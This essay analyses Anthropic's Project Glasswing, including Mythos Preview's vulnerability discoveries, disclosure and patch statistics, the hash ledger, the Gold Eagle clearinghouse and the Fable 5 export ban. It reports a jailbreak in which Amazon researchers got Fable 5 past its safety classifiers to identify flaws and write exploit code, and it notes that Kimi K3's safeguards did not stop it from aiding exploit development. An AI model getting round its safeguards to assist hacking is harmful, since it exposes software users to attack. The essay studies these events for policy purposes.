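Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general skill at programming and reasoning; Anthropic did not build the model as a security tool. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Maintainers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement on 7 April.

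Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing with eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model to search their own code and open source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open source security organisations.

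On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

Some evidence of the model's ability comes from outside Anthropic. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of its simulated attacks on computer networks. But AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

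At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners themselves had pushed for this rule because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might target known members. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

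Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open source maintainers, the press and the public, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. They must still allow reasonable time for a patch and avoid details that would help an attacker. The change matters most for shared components. Under a strict reading of the old rule, a bank that found a flaw in software could not have warned other banks that used it.

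### How the restriction fits the disclosure cycle

Glasswing combined two kinds of secrecy. Anthropic withheld the model, as OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. Anthropic and its partners also kept quiet about each flaw the model found while someone prepared a patch, which is ordinary coordinated disclosure with an AI model doing the searching. The patches connect the two, because each one installed makes a similar model a little less dangerous. An attacker who later gets such a model can't use a flaw that the victim has already repaired.

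On this reasoning, the restriction should last until people have installed patches for the flaws that a comparable model would easily find. Nobody can tell when that point has come, partly because each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed. After Mozilla had searched Firefox with one Claude model, the next one found 271 more vulnerabilities. Repairing everything Mythos Preview can find would protect people from attackers with a model of the same strength, but it would protect them less reliably from attackers with a stronger one.

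Eric Rescorla's doubt from 2004 also applies here, since patching the flaws Claude finds helps only if an attacker's model would find them too. Early evidence suggests that different searchers often find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This overlap makes patching more valuable, but it also raises the risk that an attacker will find a flaw that waits a long time in Anthropic's queue.

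### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open source software. It does not cover what Glasswing partners find in their own products. On 2 November 2026 it gave these figures:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
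| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Confirmed findings that went to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Findings that went to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 629 |

The main totals are 6,009 confirmed flaws, 5,087 reports and 629 patches. Maintainers had received reports of 1,862 of the confirmed flaws, or 31%. The other 3,225 reports took a separate route and may contain false positives, so dividing all reports by confirmed flaws would overstate that share as 85%.

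Anthropic sends unreviewed findings partly because some maintainers ask for them. Before its researchers had finished checking and filing their first Firefox bug, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each case. This suits Mozilla, which has paid staff to sort the reports. A volunteer who receives the same unreviewed reports has to do the checking that the outside firms would have done.

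The 629 patches are not simply a subset of the 3,635 either, because a patch counts whether or not the maintainer ever replied. The dashboard also counts 733 identifiers, not all of them public yet. There are more identifiers than patches because one flaw can have both a CVE identifier and an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a flaw can get an identifier before it has a patch. None of the figures measure how many users have installed the patches.

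The firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes previously reported flaws and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could never reach the code. Some of the 4,147 confirmed findings that Anthropic has not reported therefore probably don't need a report, but many do, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to send them. About 28,000 more candidates have had neither outside review nor a report.

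About 12% of the reported findings therefore have a known patch. This figure mixes reports sent last week with reports sent in spring. A better measure would take the reports sent by a certain date and follow them for six months. Even so, the pace of patching is not encouraging. Garrity found 421 patches on the dashboard in late August, so maintainers added 208 in the following ten weeks, about three a day. At that pace they would need roughly four years for the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial, which would shorten the list, but somebody has to read them to identify which ones.

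### Why repair is slow

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws it had reported. Many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Its reports were also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much.

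The first reason has weakened since May because the oldest reports have passed the 90-day deadline. The third has probably become stronger. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The CVE catalogue grew by an average of 174 flaws a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to a Cisco engineer cited by Infosecurity Magazine.

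Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had finished patching, about one in seven at the time, so it may understate how long patching takes.

Companies that repair their own code fix flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that searches a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a less capable model. They did not need to report each flaw to an outside maintainer, wait for a reply or agree on a disclosure date. Much of the delay in open source therefore seems to come from the handover between finder and maintainer, and from a shortage of maintainers.

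The AI companies disagree about how much deadlines can help with this. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default because OpenAI expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to resolve. Anthropic is moving toward stricter deadlines, with the 30-day limit for serious flaws that starts in January.

### What the published hashes prove

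Anthropic wants credit for finding flaws that it can't yet describe, so it publishes a hash of each one. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string.

For each finding, Anthropic writes a file containing the project's name, the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it and its severity ratings. It puts the file's hash in a public ledger. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can check its hash against the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic had that exact description when the hash first appeared. The researchers who broke the Megamos chip did the same with their banned paper in 2013.

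A matching hash does not show that the flaw was real or serious, since a false claim can be hashed too. It also does not confirm the ledger's date, because that date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance. An outsider would need an old copy of the ledger to check it.

A dishonest company could publish hashes of thousands of guesses and later reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's rules guard against this by requiring it to keep every hash and mark abandoned findings as withdrawn. But the ledger had 7,349 entries in November, about a fifth of the number of candidates, and the public has only Anthropic's total for the rest.

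Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has used the ledger to test the company's claims. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The gap matters because Anthropic's early announcements relied heavily on counts of serious flaws. Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard reported 421.

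Updates to the ledger were also slow. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten unpublished findings that were past the 90-day limit and 168 that would reach it within a month. Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August, so for most of the summer nobody outside the company could tell whether it was following its own policy.

Garrity's reason for doubting the confirmation rate is less convincing. He points out that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, but Anthropic withdraws an entry whenever it edits the details, since the edit changes the hash, so a withdrawal often doesn't mean the finding was wrong. His better example is curl, a program for transferring data, whose lead developer examined five findings from Mythos and accepted one as a vulnerability. Five findings in one project are too few to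 weigh against the firms' 6,376 reviews, but the developer, unlike the firms, doesn't work for Anthropic.

To its credit, Anthropic has corrected some of its own figures. Three totals, including the number of reports, were lower in November than in October because it had discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of each other. The duplicates also meant that maintainers had spent time on the same bug twice.

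### Gold Eagle

If several AI companies search the same code, maintainers will get duplicate reports. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that is supposed to help. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for it, and the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) manage it. Participation is voluntary.

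The legal site Mondaq describes how Gold Eagle is meant to work. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure send it flaws found by AI. Gold Eagle checks them, removes duplicates, decides which are most urgent and passes them to the vendors through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC. It can also coordinate who searches what, so that two companies don't scan the same code. People who find flaws in the traditional way continue to use VINCE directly.

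Removing duplicates and ranking the rest should save maintainers some work. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a conference in August, which means accepting that many real flaws will wait. But Gold Eagle does not write patches for volunteers or pay them, and most of the delay in open source seems to be in getting patches written.

It also revives the worry about governments collecting unpatched flaws. The Department of War has reasons to want such flaws for its own operations, as the National Security Agency did when it kept EternalBlue. A company that objects can decline to take part, unlike a vendor under China's reporting rule. Companies may also hesitate because the main US law protecting them from liability when they share cyber threat information was due to expire on 30 September. Mondaq advised participants to look for protection in contracts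 if Congress let the law lapse.

### Fable 5, the export ban and GPT-6 Astra

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that to its knowledge nobody else had either. On 9 June it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

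Fable 5's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made them block many harmless requests too. A jailbreak, which is a way around the classifiers, will then usually give access only to that harmless material. The company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before release, which may explain how its position changed so fast. Outsiders had little time to examine the change.

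Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Gold's CNN article *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) confirms the ban and identifies Amazon as the partner whose report of a jailbreak led to it.

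Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. The government has not published a technical case in reply, so only Anthropic's account is available in any detail. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

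The order handled a reported flaw in almost the opposite way to coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the order gave no details of the problem and that officials had given only verbal evidence, whereas a finder normally sends the vendor the steps to reproduce a flaw. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter on disclosure policy, objected that the government had published no technical threshold and that outsiders could see no way to appeal. The government could answer that a jailbreak of a hacking model might do damage within hours, which would justify acting quickly but would not explain why it gave Anthropic so little information.

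On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity, according to a letter described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interferes more often with ordinary programming.

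The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview while the order was in force. The order showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from every user the same day, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2 after publishing it.

Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. A scale agreed in advance might have prevented the June dispute if the government had accepted it.

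OpenAI has restricted its models in similar ways. In April it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for security work, only to members of a vetted programme. In June the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. In early September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on its scale, which none of its models had reached before. *Policy Pulse* reports that Astra had found two previously unknown flaws on its own during testing. OpenAI released Astra anyway, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

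By the autumn, both companies were selling the general model widely while restricting access to its hacking ability. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single Glasswing list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved existing members into one of them.

### How much time this bought

The general public got Fable 5 nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If its classifiers work as Anthropic says, that release did not give attackers the ability to exploit vulnerabilities. The more important date is when someone releases a comparable model without effective safeguards, most likely one with open weights.

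AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best public estimate of that delay. It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI warned defenders would have less time to prepare.

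If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The dashboard's count of 629 patches dates from five days before the end of that period. Anthropic's own forecast was later. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

AISI's gap may not apply to Mythos Preview. The gap is based on two models, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so matching it may take longer than matching an ordinary release. A joint British and American test supports this a little. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that did better than GLM-5.2, was still far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits,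 so anyone who downloads it can use whatever offensive ability it has. Attackers can also do a lot with weaker models. Anthropic says many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

The time gained looks too short for open source software on any of these estimates. At three patches a day, an extra month allows about 90 patches, which users still have to install. The restriction probably did more good at companies that could repair their own products, such as Mozilla. By Anthropic's count, partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. If they fixed most of them, people who use Windows, iPhones and the large cloud services are considerably safer. But no total for the partners' repairs is public, so outsiders have little way to check this, the strongest part of the case for Glasswing.

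### Who should choose the defenders

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed a public procedure for situations like this one. A developer, outside tester or government evaluator who discovered a dangerous ability in an AI model would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies responsible for that kind of threat, to give them as much time as possible to prepare defences. O'Brien and his colleagues borrowed the idea from software disclosure, but the report would describe what a model can do instead of a flaw in it.

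Glasswing had some of the same purpose as the proposal but no coordinator. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials but chose the partners and wrote the terms itself. Gold Eagle is a government coordinator, but it handles individual flaws, not models' abilities. The June order came closer to the proposal, with a classified test of models' abilities and a voluntary 30-day period for the government to examine a model before release. Thirty days is enough time to warn people but, judging by the patching figures, probably far too little to repair much.

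Johannes Kaspar Clos, a disclosure specialist at the EU's cybersecurity agency, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine in April that he would have preferred to hear about such capabilities before companies released the products. A US coordinator would not necessarily help him, because the export ban targeted foreign nationals and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

A public coordinator would help most with the complaint that Anthropic favoured certain firms. The launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that were left out. The Next Web notes that the new sharing rules did not remove this advantage, because outsiders still hear only what a partner decides to tell them. The smaller cloud companies had the same complaint over Meltdown.

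Anthropic defends its selection by saying it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with Apple or the Linux Foundation, whose patches also protect people outside Glasswing. But those patches don't fix the code of a small company that writes its own software for hospitals, and the company can't search that code with the best model. Wider access is also risky because each new member could misuse the model or lose control of its account. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, and in June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

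The programme also had no end date. Anthropic tied general release to its own progress on safeguards rather than to the number of patches. In April, software maintainers could not know whether they had two months or two years. Even on 2 June, they could not have guessed that a related model would be public a week later.

A fixed date would have been partly a guess, because it depended on when other companies would have similar models, which Anthropic could only forecast. Anthropic could still have set a minimum, for instance by promising not to put any model of this class on general release before a certain day, and given a month's notice of any change. This would have limited its commercial freedom somewhat, and a rival could have released a similar model first. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. Such a body would be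 better placed to choose members fairly, but it could hold back only the models of companies that agreed to take part.
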